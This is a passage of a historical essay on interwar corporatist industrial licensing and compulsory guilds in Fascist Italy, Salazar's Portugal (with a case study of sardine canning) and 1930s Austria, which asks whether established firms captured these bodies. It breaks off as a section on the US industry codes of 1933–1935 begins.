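| 1941 | 1,164 | 59.2% | Wartime freeze |
| 1942 | 2,418 | 70.6% | Wartime freeze |

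The refusal rate nearly doubled in the first year of the new procedure and rose again in the second. Refusals rose from about 24 per cent of applications in 1933–37 to about 33 per cent in 1938–39. The inquiry found this odd, because a government preparing for war should have been keen to add industrial capacity. It cautiously suggested that the industry representatives had applied stricter criteria to protect established interests.

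That may well be right, but the figures alone don't prove it. The longer list of April 1937 brought many more kinds of factory under the law, and the number of applications rose by more than two-thirds the following year, so the ministry may have been judging a different mix of projects. Officials had also refused 35 per cent of applications in 1933–34, almost as high a share as the industry representatives refused in 1939. 1937 was an unusually lenient year, so any comparison that starts there exaggerates the change.

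The inquiry relied more on testimony than on the numbers. People with experience of the system said that industry representatives could not be brought to put the general interest above their own, and the inquiry was pessimistic about whether industries could govern themselves. It judged that the officials had been more objective, but it took the point of view of the bodies that had administered the law, so officials were partly assessing themselves.

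Refusal rates also leave out companies that never applied for a licence. The fine for running an unlicensed plant was at most 10,000 lire, trivial beside the likely profits, and until the end of 1941 there was no penalty for building one. Many companies therefore started building before applying or while their application was pending. If the ministry refused, they applied for a pardon and pointed to the workers who would lose their jobs, and the ministry usually gave in.

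Small and medium-sized companies could evade the licensing law most easily, because the overworked inspectors were less likely to notice them. Their competitors watched them more closely, and rivals had reported most of the violations that inspectors pursued. The law was therefore easier to evade than it looked, and much of its enforcement depended on established companies.

### Licences that nobody used

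Companies built few of the plants that the ministry approved. The Camera dei deputati inquiry counted 414 new plants completed between 1933 and 1940, about 16 per cent of those authorised. It concluded that companies treated a licence as insurance against competition. Because the ministry tried to match capacity to demand, a company's licence for a certain kind of plant made rivals less likely to get one, even if the company never built. The company could still build if conditions became favourable.

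About three-quarters of the new plants that the ministry approved in the main industries up to 1941 belonged to small companies, those with less than 5 million lire of capital. Large companies, with more than 100 million, received 199 licences but built one plant, while small companies built 270.

The inquiry concluded from this gap that the groups with the most political and economic power had used the corporative meetings to grab the most promising projects, with no intention of carrying them out, so that small and medium-sized companies could not grow stronger.

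The two sets of numbers do not match exactly. Medium-sized companies appear to have built 143 plants with 140 licences, probably because the count of completed plants runs to 1946 and the count of licences stops in 1941. Large plants also take longer to build, and the war cut off the supply of steel and cement. But these problems could hardly have reduced 199 plants to one. The practice was conspicuous enough that Confindustria set its own members deadlines for starting work. When the war came, shortages were a convenient reason for members to ask for extensions.

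This is the best Italian evidence that dominant firms gained at the expense of smaller ones, and not just that industry as a whole gained at the expense of newcomers. It would partly meet Carpenter and Moss's demand for proof of intent and action, though the inquiry inferred the motive from the pattern of unused licences and from other writers' observations. It does not show that the corporations created the problem. The count begins in 1933, so large companies obtained some of these licences while officials still had the majority.

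### Steel and artificial fibres

Established companies had limited influence in steel. The government began requiring permission for new defence plants in 1929 and clarified in 1932 that the rule covered steelworks. The ministry could decide as it saw fit, after consulting the defence committee. The 1933 law put steel under the ordinary licensing procedure, and metals became one of the industries with the most refusals.

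In January 1933, the same month as the licensing law, the government set up the Istituto per la Ricostruzione Industriale (IRI), a state holding company that took over the industrial shares of failing banks. IRI came to control the four largest steel companies, which made 75 per cent of Italy's pig iron and 45 per cent of its raw steel.

A commission on the future of the industry recommended making more steel from ore, in large integrated mills, and less from imported scrap. This threatened the older steelworks, which ran on scrap. The commission wanted to disturb existing interests as little as possible, so it proposed that the integrated mills use little scrap themselves and pass most of what they produced to the older works. IRI took on most of the investment, including a new mill.

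The Camera dei deputati inquiry names integrated steelmaking as one of the projects that established interests would have obstructed without the policy of autarky, or national self-sufficiency. The same policy helped the makers of artificial fibres, whom the cotton manufacturers fought tenaciously. In both industries the government wanted the plants for its own reasons and overrode the incumbents, although the older steelmakers got something in return.

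IRI was also an incumbent. Some witnesses complained to the inquiry that IRI's companies made money only because the state favoured them or barred outside companies from building or expanding. If they were right, the licensing system protected the state's own businesses as well as private ones, and in steel the government owned the largest company that stood to gain from a refused licence.

### Effects on productivity

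*A Tale of Two Fascisms* (Giordano and Giugliano, 2012) compares new estimates of labour productivity in Italian industry between 1911 and 1951 with changes in competition policy. Productivity boomed in the early years of Fascism, but the boom ended and went into reverse after the regime adopted a more interventionist industrial policy. Over the whole period, policies that reduced competition were associated with slower productivity growth.

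In the journal version, *A tale of two Fascisms* (2015), Giordano and Giugliano go further and say that the change of policy in about 1926–27 caused a marked slowdown. The slowdown began five or six years before the laws on cartels and plant licences, so it is hard to blame on either. The lira also rose sharply in those years, which hurt exporters, and the Depression soon followed. The research supports the view that the regime's general turn against competition did harm, but it does not isolate the effect of compulsory cartels or of licensing.

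Not every historian accepts even the general point. Salamone (2025) reviews the dispute in *Chasing the perfida Albione*. Zamagni, for example, argues that protection allowed large companies to earn monopoly profits but also to make investments that were crucial to Italy's postwar growth.

Salamone also compares manufacturing productivity in Italy and Britain in the late 1930s, using the two countries' industrial censuses. An earlier estimate had put Italy at about 35 per cent of the British level in 1936. Salamone's figures are somewhat higher but still show a large gap. Italy did comparatively well in textiles and, to a lesser extent, in iron and steel and in chemicals.

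Chemicals and metals together accounted for more than half of all licence applications between 1933 and 1939. The industries with the most licensing were therefore not the ones that lagged furthest behind Britain. This fits poorly with the simple claim that licences ruined Italian industry, but a comparison at a single date cannot show how these industries would have done if newcomers had been free to build plants.

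### Who was in charge

No single account fits the regime's whole period. Until 1933 Salvemini and the other sceptics were right about the corporations, which still existed only in law. They were less right about the recognised associations, which were fully at work from 1926 and brought organised labour under the state, as Rocco had designed them to do. Employers benefited without having to capture any institution, because the government wanted the same result for its own reasons.

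From 1933 to 1937 the state had more power than industry. Officials dominated the licensing commission, though Confindustria was their most influential adviser, and the government's largest interventions bypassed the corporations. IRI took over the shares of the three biggest commercial banks, acquiring 94 per cent of Banca Commerciale Italiana, 78 per cent of Credito Italiano and 94 per cent of Banco di Roma. It also gained control of about 90 per cent of the merchant fleet. Salvati (2006) describes such public agencies as an administrative response to economic crisis that goes back to the years after the First World War.

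However, the state did not always direct the companies it owned. Several of IRI's managers told the post-war inquiry that its companies had kept their autonomy and mostly behaved like private ones. Others disputed this and complained of political appointments.

The case for capture is most convincing for 1938 and 1939, when established companies had a majority on the committees that judged their potential competitors, refusals rose even though the government had reason to want more factories, and large companies held licences they did not use. Even then, capture covered only part of economic policy. The companies could keep out a newcomer the government did not care about, but they could not stop a plant it wanted for autarky or war. The licensing record is consistent with Williamson's description of the regime as "an uneasy alliance" between the Fascists and the older elites, including large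 industry.

In June 1940 the government froze new industrial building for the rest of the war and allowed exceptions only for the country's higher needs. The high refusal rates of 1941 and 1942 are therefore mostly evidence of wartime rationing, not of competitors' influence. A decree of November 1942 weakened the advisers further by letting the ministry decide without them if they had not replied within a month.

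After the war the inquiry asked industrialists, officials, trade unionists and scholars whether Italy should keep the licences. About half opposed them and a fifth supported them unconditionally. The most common complaint was that the system had entrenched privileged groups. In March 1946 the government replaced the licences with a duty to give notice of a new plant. The ministry had 30 days to object and could do so only if a central commission agreed. Its power to object was to end by the middle of 1947.

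## Portugal's Estado Novo: compulsory guilds and industrial licensing

Portugal licensed factories from 1931, two years before Italy, until 1974, so its record covers decades of peace and growth as well as the Depression and the war. Some of the best evidence comes from the sardine canning industry. From 1932 canners had to belong to a body that set prices and quality standards, and their representatives later gave an opinion on each application to open a rival cannery.

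### Guilds, boards and late corporations

António de Oliveira Salazar, a professor of political economy, became finance minister under a military dictatorship in 1928 and prime minister in 1932. The constitution of March 1933 declared Portugal a "unitary and corporative republic". That September, the National Labour Statute, which drew on Italy's Charter of Labour and a papal encyclical, set out the corporatist system, and decrees issued the same day created most of its parts. The new system banned strikes and lockouts, and organised workers into small local unions under constant state supervision and employers into *grémios*, or guilds.

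The decree on guilds let the government create a guild in any industrial, commercial or agricultural sector. Every firm in the sector had to join it and accept its decisions. From 1934 businesses could also set up a guild themselves, and it became the recognised association for the sector once half the businesses in that sector had agreed.

Only 91 of the 559 employers' guilds in 1967 were compulsory, according to Williamson's *Corporatism and the Portuguese Estado Novo 1933–74*. The compulsory guilds mattered more than their number suggests, because the government gave voluntary guilds no lasting economic powers. Madureira's *Cartelization and Corporatism* (2007) finds that sectors with compulsory guilds never produced more than about 10 per cent of industrial output, but produced around half of agricultural output, mainly wheat and wine.

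The government treated employers far more gently than workers. It closed more than 750 workers' organisations and seized their property, but let employers keep their old associations. Important industries such as cork and metalworking went for years without a guild, and many of their firms lobbied through the old associations instead. Portugal therefore lacked the single association per sector that Schmitter describes.

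The Corporative Chamber only advised on bills, and the government picked all its members until 1960. Cardoso and Ferreira describe it as a "lateral body" beside the directly elected parliament, though Salazar chose the ruling party's candidates for that parliament too.

The regime planned corporations as the top tier of the system. It drafted a law for them in 1938 but did not pass one until 1956, and it took another decade to set up the last of the eleven. Professionals and business managers filled the workers' seats, and state observers could veto any proposal or halt a meeting. The corporations had little money and even less influence, and Williamson writes that they ended up as "small offices up back streets".

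In the meantime, state agencies known as bodies of economic coordination ran the sectors. The government set up 23 of them between 1936 and 1945 to control imports, develop exports and coordinate production. They fixed prices and quotas, and supervised the compulsory guilds where these existed. Officials called them "pre-corporative" because they were supposed to hand their work over to the corporations eventually, but they never did.

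### Why the canners wanted a compulsory body

About half the canning firms in business in 1934 were founded during the First World War or the boom just after it. During the 1920s the industry's capacity grew by a third, while foreign demand stayed at roughly 35,000 tonnes a year. Of the 205 manufacturers on the official register, 140 used less than half their capacity, and the largest tended to have the most idle machinery.

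The canners first tried voluntary agreements on prices and shared brands, and they also lobbied. After their first national congress, in 1927, the military government banned new canning firms. Historians have seen this ban as the beginning of industrial licensing, and Henriques remarks in *A “Organização Nacional das conservas de peixe”* that the state was interventionist before it was corporatist. The canners had won protection from new rivals several years before Portugal had a corporatist constitution or any guilds.

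The ban did nothing about the firms already in the market. Sardines became plentiful again just as the Depression cut demand, and the value of canned-fish exports fell by 38.5 per cent between 1930 and 1933. Salazar toured the canning ports in 1931 and blamed Portuguese firms for undercutting one another abroad. The main employers' federation asked for compulsory regional cartels. Salazar proposed a single body with a monopoly of exports, which neither the canners nor the export merchants wanted, and the government abandoned the idea.

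In 1932 the government created a consortium of sardine canners and exporters. Every firm had to enrol, and the government appointed the consortium's managers and could dissolve it. The consortium set minimum export prices, inspected exports, classified products and lent money against goods in its warehouses. A levy of 25 centavos on each kilogram exported paid for this, and most of the money went on staff and inspection. The minister responsible for it was Sebastião Ramires, a canner who had led the producers' section of the employers' federation. Madureira calls the consortium the "blueprint" for later compulsory bodies in flour milling, wine, rice, resin and wool.

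### Rules for a better sardine

The main quality rule banned canning in winter. Sardines are lean and dry in the four coldest months and make a poor product, so the ban protected the reputation of Portuguese exports. It also cut production in an industry with too much capacity, and there is no way to tell how much each purpose mattered.

The closure hurt some members more than others. In Matosinhos, in the north, rough seas often stopped fishing in winter anyway, and many workers in the Algarve had small plots of land to live off. Setúbal had a large specialised workforce with no other work. The consortium had to organise relief for idle workers, and the closure broke down in 1936, partly because the relief was not enough.

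Control of tin plate, all of it imported, gave the authorities a stronger hold over production. They bought it wholesale and distributed it to factories in proportion to what each had produced in 1930–32. A canner who wanted to grow had to find tin plate beyond that share.

According to Madureira, the canners obeyed the price rules and competed on whatever the rules left open. They mixed olive oil with cheap vegetable oils that spoiled the flavour. They pushed the price of a basket of fish down from 80 escudos to 50. They also kept canning in winter despite the ban, and sold similar fish as sardines. In 1936 the government began to tolerate winter canning, provided the tins carried the words "winter fish" or "Portuguese winter sardines". In 1938 it took over all exports to the United States for three years and sold them under a single brand.

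The minimum prices did not hold either. The consortium worked out 17 of them for different formats and markets, but it had no staff abroad to check what importers charged, and agents there sold below the minimum. By 1936 fraud was so common that the consortium's council described the rule as a penalty on honest firms.

Historians disagree about whether quality rose. Madureira thinks it fell, and points to the American market, where Portuguese sardines lost ground to Norwegian sprats and faced strict customs inspection. Henriques doubts this, because inspection and laboratory testing had increased and the authorities controlled access to raw materials. Neither has a direct measure of quality. Madureira accepts that sales to France, Belgium and England, where buyers wanted the best grades, did not suffer much, so the damage was probably greatest among the cheaper products. Total sardine exports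 rose from 29,200 tonnes in 1933 to 43,700 in 1939, but this shows only that there was demand at the price, not that quality improved.

The consortium does not seem to have driven small firms out. The employers' federation counted about 400 factories in 1926, roughly twice as many as in 1934. Most of the fall probably came before the consortium existed, since the register for the early 1930s already listed only 205 manufacturers. There were 171 factories in 1940 and 163 in 1964. The consortium's loans particularly helped small firms, which could borrow very little from private banks. In May 1954 a canners' trade journal, which Conservas de Portugal (1954) reproduces, still listed the industry's problems as too many factories, too little production in each, and sales below cost.

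Other guilds were harder on small businesses. In resin and wool, Madureira describes minimum-size requirements as attempts to "annihilate" small and medium-sized firms. In the port wine trade, the rules kept new firms out. Compulsory membership could therefore protect or destroy small firms, depending on who had influence in the industry and what they wanted.

### How to get a licence

A decree of February 1931 introduced industrial licensing, or *condicionamento industrial*, as a temporary measure against both excessive and insufficient competition. A law of 1937 made it permanent. In most industries, anyone opening, moving or altering a factory needed permission. The system affected about 60 per cent of industrial firms and half of industrial employment, according to Henriques (2019), in *Política económica e modernização industrial no Estado Novo*.

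A canner who wanted to install even a single can-sealing machine went through these steps:

1. The canner applied, with a justification and a timetable for the work.
2. The national directorate of industrial services published the application in its bulletin.
3. Existing manufacturers could object, and the applicant could reply.
4. The canners' guild gave its opinion, followed by the engineers of the Portuguese Institute of Canned Fish, the coordination body that replaced the consortium in 1936, and then by the institute's General Council, which included the heads of the guilds.
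5. The directorate studied the case and made a recommendation.
6. The minister decided, and the directorate published the result.

Competitors therefore had a say at three points, but they rarely used the public one. Between 1937 and 1964 there were more than 3,000 applications to set up or alter canneries, and competitors filed 115 objections. A canner who could rely on the guild to advise against a newcomer had little reason to object in the bulletin.

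J. M. Brandão de Brito, the leading historian of the system, calculated that between 1948 and 1965 the Portuguese government refused more than half of applications for new factories but approved 80 per cent of applications to alter existing ones. Figures compiled by Henriques show the same pattern in canning in most years.

| Year | Canning factories | Applications for new plants approved | Applications to alter plants approved |
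|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 163 | 67% | 98% |
| 1953 | 154 | 25% | 85% |
| 1956 | 175 | 21% | 91% |
| 1959 | 173 | 43% | 98% |
| 1962 | 169 | 25% | 79% |
| 1964 | 163 | 80% | 96% |

The high approval rate for new plants in 1964 reflects tuna canneries in the Azores, which were exempt from licensing. At least one of the 1962 figures must be wrong, because Henriques also gives an overall approval rate of 88 per cent for that year, which is higher than either of the rates it combines.

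The gap between the last two columns is better evidence of protection than a high refusal rate would be. If officials had been worried only about excess capacity, they should have been wary of expansion by existing firms too. However, some of the alterations only replaced old machines and added little capacity.

Applications to set up or alter canneries fell from 1,651 in 1937–45 to 626 in 1955–64, although exports were growing fast. New exemptions account for part of the fall. Henriques thinks potential newcomers had also learned not to bother applying. Existing licences became valuable, even those of factories with no future, because buying one was the only other way into the industry.

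### Canners as judges of their competitors

In the set of applications that Henriques examined, the guild for the eastern Algarve gave its opinion on 27 between 1936 and 1974, supporting 13 and opposing 14. All but one of those it opposed were for new factories, reopened factories or new product lines. The guild's reasons included poor locations, inadequate equipment and a shortage of fish, any of which might have been a real problem. It also objected to competition with projects sponsored by the industry's own corporatist body, such as fish by-product plants.

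An unfavourable opinion from a guild could keep a company from expanding, as happened to a small cannery in Murtosa, on the coast south of Porto. It opened in 1943 with a licence to can eels in a vinegar marinade. The next year it asked to can fish in oil and sauces as well, so that it could use the catch local boats landed on a nearby beach. The northern canners' guild advised against it and the minister refused. The company tried again in 1960, because the eels were running out, and got the same answer. A third attempt also failed. The company received permission in 1974, when licensing ended.

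The canners were even more worried about a strong competitor. Early in the Second World War, Massó, the largest canning firm in the Vigo region of Spain, tried to buy two factories in Matosinhos. Massó owned a patent on continuous cooking ovens that could have raised productivity. Every canner on the institute's General Council opposed the purchase. They argued that modern machinery would have serious social consequences, that Massó would sell Portuguese sardines abroad at a loss, and that a firm with such profits and standing would soon gain access to "the most important posts in the corporatist organisation". The government refused the purchase, and the institute considered buying the factories itself to keep them out of foreign hands.

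The last argument is unusually frank. The canners said in a meeting that they expected a dominant firm to take over the body that regulated them. They may have exaggerated to win the case. The regime distrusted foreign investors anyway, so the minister might have refused Massó whatever the canners said. In Olhão, the local guild supported one sale of two factories only if the company's deed barred the majority owner's husband from becoming a partner if she married a foreigner.

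Licensing also protected canners from firms that used the same fish for other purposes. In 1946 the minister rejected more than a hundred applications from fish salters in a single order. The salters, who had no representation in the sector's corporatist bodies, met and demanded it. Until at least 1970, the government almost always refused applications to freeze fish, while Spain encouraged freezing and built up a large industry. The refusals kept the price of sardines down for the canners, but also delayed the canners' use of refrigeration, which could have evened out their own supply of fish.

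But the government did not always do what the canners wanted. Between 1937 and 1950, firms in Setúbal and the Algarve applied 18 times to move factories to Matosinhos, where fish was more plentiful. The northern guild opposed the moves, but the government refused only one. It let Algarve Exportador, the largest firm in the industry, move its Lisbon factory north only if the firm kept a can-making workshop in Lisbon and the same number of permanent workers. The firm's manager considered such workshops inefficient.

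The canners also disliked licensing when it applied to their own machines. In Setúbal they complained of delays, and of fines for installing equipment before their permits arrived. From 1932 until 1948 a firm could add a sealing machine only by scrapping or sealing up an old one in front of an inspector. Some engineers at the institute wanted to let firms install any machines they liked, or merge small workshops into efficient factories. Canners on the General Council opposed such changes more than once, even though guild reports generally wanted private business to have more freedom.

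Henriques gives the whole system a mixed verdict. Licensing helped the industry specialise in sardines in oil and did not stop it from growing. The number of sealing machines rose from 732 in 1943 to 1,167 in 1964. But firms had little reason to develop new technology or products, and when sardines became scarce in the late 1960s they had nothing else to sell. Between 1970 and 1973, 15 canning firms with 941 workers closed in Matosinhos alone.

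### Whose instrument were the guilds?

The guilds can be read as a way for established firms to keep rivals out or as a way for the state to control business. Madureira thinks the balance between the two changed, and that the system favoured owners until about 1936 because the government had built it from what their associations asked for. The public soon began to resent it. Newspapers reported abuses of monopoly power, and in 1934 the official in charge of the corporations wrote to Salazar that the guilds would tend to become "trusts that are hated by public opinion" unless the state prepared to direct them.

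Salazar could not easily abolish the guilds, because the government had no other way to reach individual firms. Instead, it added layers of control. A matter that began in a district guild might have to go through a national federation, a coordination board and a ministry. By 1945 the corporatist bodies employed 11,400 people, nearly half as many as the central and local civil service had employed ten years earlier.

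The state increased its control over canning at the same time. The government appointed a secretary-general to the consortium in 1933. Several board members resigned in 1934 and 1935 as the consortium grew unpopular, and a decree then forbade anyone chosen as a director of the new guilds to refuse the post. The institute that took over in 1936 collected all the export revenue and left the guilds in control of only 15 per cent of the industry's welfare funds.

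The licensing files are not enough to determine whether the minister followed the canners or the canners followed him. In 30 applications by Algarve Exportador, the minister's decision differed from the institute's opinion only once. He may have signed whatever the canners recommended, or, since the General Council cleared its most important decisions informally with him first, the canners may have recommended what they already knew he would accept. Cases where the two sides wanted different things are more informative. The moves to Matosinhos suggest that the government could overrule a guild when it chose to, and the Murtosa case suggests that it often saw no reason to.

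Canning is also a poor test of whether dominant firms take over such bodies, because most canners were small and the largest had to accept inconvenient conditions. The case looks more like protection of a whole industry in which small firms had considerable influence.

The evidence about dominant firms comes from industry as a whole. Harry Makler, whose research Williamson summarises, surveyed Portugal's leading industrialists and found that 46 per cent held a corporatist or other public post alongside their business one. Most industrialists thought the guilds a poor way to get what they wanted. Only the very largest found them useful, mainly because they could dominate them and so block the one channel open to smaller competitors. The largest firms went directly to ministers and senior officials instead, hired civil servants as executives and gained a strong presence in the coordination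 bodies.

If Makler is right, putting state agencies above the guilds did not end the influence of big business, because men from the largest firms took posts in the agencies too. Holding a post does not prove that a businessman used it to benefit his firm, and the regime also gave out posts to win businessmen's support. But for decades people moved from business into the state and from the state into business, and Williamson concludes that Portuguese corporatism protected big capital in a way that Mussolini's did not.

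One conglomerate, Companhia União Fabril, came to account for about a fifth of Portuguese industry. Licensing may well have helped it by keeping competitors small, but the tax system also favoured large companies and the government held wages down, so it might have grown very large without guilds.

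## Austria, 1934–1938: a corporatist constitution mostly left on paper

Austria's corporatist regime lasted less than four years, from the constitution of 1 May 1934 until Germany annexed the country in March 1938, while Portugal took more than thirty to set up its corporations. Austria set up only two of its seven planned estates (*Berufsstände*). But the craft guilds already existed, and the regime closed the trades to newcomers and then let the guilds fix prices and fine their members. The main beneficiaries were masters with a handful of employees, so Austria is a useful check on the idea that the largest firms always end up running a compulsory body.

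### A constitution by decree

In March 1933 all three presidents of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, resigned during a heated debate. The government of Engelbert Dollfuss, which had a majority of only one or two votes, declared that parliament had put itself out of action and used the police to stop it from meeting again. From then on the government ruled by decree under a law of July 1917, which had given the wartime government powers to support the economy and supply the population. In February 1934 it crushed a socialist uprising, banned the Social Democratic Party and cancelled the party's seats.

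Raschhofer (1934) argues in *Österreichs neue Verfassung 1934* that an economic law could not authorise a new constitution. The government also had what was left of parliament approve the text. But Raschhofer calculates that even if the cancellation of seats was lawful, only 73 of the 165 members still held valid seats, and a constitutional change needed at least 83 present. Raschhofer worked at a German institute of public law and was hostile to the Austrian government, but much of the criticism is easy to check against the constitution.

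### What the estates were supposed to do

*Verfassung 1934* (1934) provided for seven estates that would manage their own occupational affairs under state supervision: agriculture and forestry, industry and mining, crafts, trade and transport, finance, the free professions, and the public service. Each estate except the public service would eventually bring employers and workers together, making it a corporation in the corporatist sense.

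The estates would send 70 to 80 representatives to a Federal Economic Council. Each estate would get at least three seats, and its share would depend on how many people worked in it, including employees. Very large firms would therefore add to their sector's seats only through the number of people they employed. Members had to be "loyal to the fatherland", and a later law would settle how the estates chose them.

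The council would have had little to do. Only the government could propose laws. The council had to give an opinion on a bill if the government classed it as wholly or mainly economic, and the government set the deadline. Once the deadline had passed, the government could go ahead with the bill whatever the council thought.

The bill then went to the Bundestag, a chamber of 59 members drawn from the Economic Council and three other advisory councils. One member explained the bill and another could speak against it. The chamber then accepted the bill unchanged or rejected it, without further debate. If the chamber rejected it, the government could call a referendum. The Bundestag could debate and amend the budget, but if it failed to decide within six weeks, the budget counted as approved.

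Raschhofer calls the Economic Council's role "extraordinarily modest" and notes that the president and government could postpone the formation of a new council indefinitely by citing a threat to public order. Raschhofer also argues that for Austria to have really rested on its estates, the government would first have had to create them.

In practice the president appointed the members of the council, because most of the estates that should have sent them did not exist. For the first two years the Heimwehr, a fascist paramilitary movement, held more places in the advisory bodies than its support in democratic elections would have justified. A manufacturer or a master baker might sit on the council, but others in his trade had not chosen him and could not remove him.

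### Why only two estates appeared

Only two estates came into being, one for the public service and one for agriculture and forestry, according to Austria-Forum's *Maiverfassung*. They were probably the easiest to create. Bauer's sympathetic guide to the government's plans, *Berufständischer Aufbau in Österreich* (1934), reports that employers and workers in farming already cooperated closely and that their organisations had the main features of an estate. In the public service the state was the employer, so there were no private employers to bring in.

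The government planned three steps for industry, crafts, trade, finance and the professions. It would first create a single trade union, then a single employers' organisation for each of the five sectors, and finally join the two sides. The social affairs minister, Neustädter-Stürmer, said on the radio in October 1934 that the last step would come gradually.

The final stage never came. The next edition of the same yearbook, *Berufständischer Aufbau in Österreich* (1936), lists representative bodies for all seven groups and presents them as the second-to-last stage. Employers and workers still had separate organisations.

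*„Berufsstand“ oder „Stand“?*, a study of the idea in interwar Austria, argues that the plan failed because estates grow up over time and no government can found one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the government did found two. Lack of time is a simpler reason, given how long Portugal needed. The government also had little to gain from completing the system, since it already controlled legislation and a working estate might have used its right of self-government. The third step also required workers to sit as equals with their employers under a government that had just destroyed the workers' party by force.

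### Leagues for employers, one union for workers

The bodies of the first two steps therefore became the regime's actual economic organisation. The workers' body was the Gewerkschaftsbund, a trade union federation that the government created by decree and that had more than 200,000 members by October 1934. Catholic trade unionists who had accepted the regime took many of the federation's leading posts, and some opposed the cuts in social benefits that began that year.

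Workers did not have to join the federation, but only the federation and its branches could sign collective agreements. As in Italy, these agreements also bound workers who had not joined.

A law of 17 October 1934 gave industrial employers their own monopoly. From January 1935, the League of Austrian Industrialists was the only body that could represent industrial and mining firms or sign collective agreements for them. Previously, firms outside the relevant association could ignore its agreements and pay less, but now the agreements normally covered them too. This protected workers and also shielded the organised firms from cheaper competitors.

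The league had to let the union federation comment before deciding anything that affected workers' important interests, but Bauer, who favoured the whole scheme, admitted that the link between the two was still loose.

Industry needed little new organization. Almost every branch already belonged to the main industrial association, directly or through a trade body, although the Tyrolean industrialists had stayed out. The older chambers of commerce, which served industry, crafts and trade together, were to lose the tasks that concerned only industry but keep shared ones such as customs, export promotion and trademarks.

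Craft producers, by contrast, automatically became guild members when they started a business, as the law had already required before the dictatorship. A 1930 count found 2,433 guilds and a later one found 2,870, including 133 in Vienna, some of which had only a few members. Employees were attached to the guilds but had few rights in them.

Alongside these compulsory guilds, craft producers had many voluntary associations. By the end of 1934 the government had dissolved all of them and replaced them with one loyal organisation, the Österreichischer Gewerbebund. Eminger's *Grenzen setzen* describes it as a regime-controlled monopoly that grew out of an existing Christian Social association. The guilds also came under political control. The liberal-leaning chambers of commerce, in which the larger craft firms were well represented, lost much of their importance.

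### Closing the trades

Austrian crafts were not a single interest. Eminger divides them into three groups by size:

- People who worked alone or with their families ran almost 45 per cent of craft businesses in 1930. They seldom had a master's certificate, lived close to poverty and competed mainly on price.
- Medium-sized producers employed up to about ten people. Most were qualified masters who served a small local market and wanted it to stay stable.
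- Large craft firms, with more than ten workers, made up about 3 per cent. They were most common in printing, building, hotels and cafés, and they wanted to expand.

The officials of the guilds and associations came mostly from the medium-sized group. Even before the Depression they complained about "botchers", meaning illicit workers but often also legal competitors who did not fit their idea of a craftsman. In 1930 leaders of the hairdressing trade applied the word to women who had trained at lawful private schools. The schools threatened the masters, who had controlled entry to the trade through apprenticeship.

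During the Depression, many medium-sized producers lost their employees and had to look for customers outside their usual district. Their organisations asked the state for stronger powers. One of the dictatorship's first emergency decrees was the *Gewerbesperre*, a general ban on opening new trades.

This was blunter than the case-by-case licensing of Italy and Portugal. Established masters had plainly wanted the protection, and it came before the constitution, the leagues and the guilds' new powers. The Portuguese canners' ban on new firms had also come first. In both countries, therefore, incumbents could get newcomers shut out without corporatist institutions, as long as the government was willing to do it by decree.

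The government's supporters defended the result openly. In September 1933 the economist Josef Dobretsberger told a meeting of craft producers that an economy of associations would replace the economy of competition. He said fewer people would rush to found businesses, and the chances of profit would be limited but more secure.

By 1936 there was pressure to relax the ban. Kargl, the president of the craft association in Lower Austria, said it would not oppose changes that helped rooted local craftsmen, preferably with families to support, set up on their own, but would guard against "elements alien to the people". Eminger places the speech within the Gewerbebund's antisemitic campaign against the "Jewish dirty competitor". The campaign shows how easily people who control entry to a trade can use that control for purposes unrelated to skill or overcapacity.

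### Minimum prices and informers

Before 1934 the guilds published recommended prices, which members largely ignored. At the end of 1934 the government allowed guilds, under certain conditions, to set binding minimum prices and gave them wider powers to fine anyone who undercut them.

The guilds used the new powers enthusiastically, sending the trade ministry a flood of proposals for rules against unfair competition, many of them about advertising. A Viennese butcher could be fined for showing prices in letters or figures more than four centimetres high, or for writing them directly on the shop window. In 1937 the bakers' guild in Styria said it wanted to restore the craft's "old, honest character" even in its outward appearance.

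Minimum prices did more damage than the rules on signs. Eminger argues that they were aimed mainly at people who worked alone and at large craft firms, since both were willing to sell cheaply. The guilds usually set the prices so high that many members could hardly avoid charging less. Shop owners sent employees into one another's shops to check prices, and reported offenders to the guild.

Some of the opposition came from the group that the rules favoured. Early in 1936, owners of Viennese hairdressing salons formed an action committee and hired a lawyer to challenge the fines in the Federal Court. They rented an anonymous post-office box because they feared attacks from competitors. They told the mayor that a businessman must be able to compete in an orderly way, and a complaint in one of the cases called the suppression of free competition "extremely harmful" and immoral. Members could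 appeal to a ministry and a court even under the dictatorship, though the anonymous post-office box suggests that complaining was risky.

The guilds mainly fined their own members rather than newcomers. They could fine an established hairdresser for charging less than most members thought respectable.

### Who had influence

Formally, neither industry nor the crafts had much influence over economic policy, because the president and government controlled the advisory councils and the timetable for laws. Their actual influence is easier to judge from what each group received.

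Medium-sized craft producers received the most visible favours: the ban on new trades, minimum prices, and official praise for their way of life. They had asked for much of this through their own organisations, so the case partly meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement to show that the industry intended the result. But the government had its own motives for granting them. It had no parliamentary majority, had outlawed the largest workers' party, and needed middle-class support. It also firmly controlled the craft association, so the producers depended on the government's goodwill.

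Eminger worked mainly from trade newspapers and ministry files, which are good evidence of how guilds used their powers and who objected. They do not measure how many people the ban kept out or how far prices rose. The masters may have gained less than they hoped from prices that so many of them ignored.

Industry's gains were less conspicuous. It kept an organisation that was already fairly united, and the law made this its only representative. The craft guilds' success shows that small producers can use a compulsory body against both weaker and stronger rivals if they hold most of its offices. It does not prove that master craftsmen had more influence with ministers than industrialists did, because the guilds had no say over tariffs, credit or the budget, which mattered more to a steelworks than the prices craftsmen charged.

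### After the dictatorship

Compulsory membership outlasted the regime. According to Austria-Forum, everyone who acquires the right to practise a trade in Austria today automatically becomes a member of the Economic Chamber. Within the chamber, the branches still have guilds and other trade organisations, which look after working conditions and apprentice training, among other things.

The political setting is very different. Parties compete for office, unions are independent of the government, and a member with a grievance can go to an independent court or the press without having to stay anonymous. In Schmitter's terms, the chamber is a hybrid of state and societal corporatism, and a self-regulatory organization of AI developers would be one too.

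Craft producers had to belong to a guild under the republic before 1933, under the dictatorship and later in democratic Austria. Compulsory membership alone therefore cannot explain the fines and informers of the mid-1930s. The guilds became oppressive when the government gave them power over prices and advertising and removed the rival associations and political parties that unhappy members could have turned to.

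Even in a democracy, compulsory membership means that a trader who dislikes what the chamber does cannot leave it and stay in business. Restrictions on entry also outlasted the dictatorship. As late as 1992, people complained that hardly any new trade in Austria remained open to everyone for long.

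## The US industry codes of 1933–1935 and the constitutional limits that followed

The United States also let industries write rules that bound everyone in a trade, but firms that objected could challenge the system in an independent court. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1935. The Court's reasons and the later cases that refined them determine how much power Congress could give an AI industry body today.

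### How the codes worked

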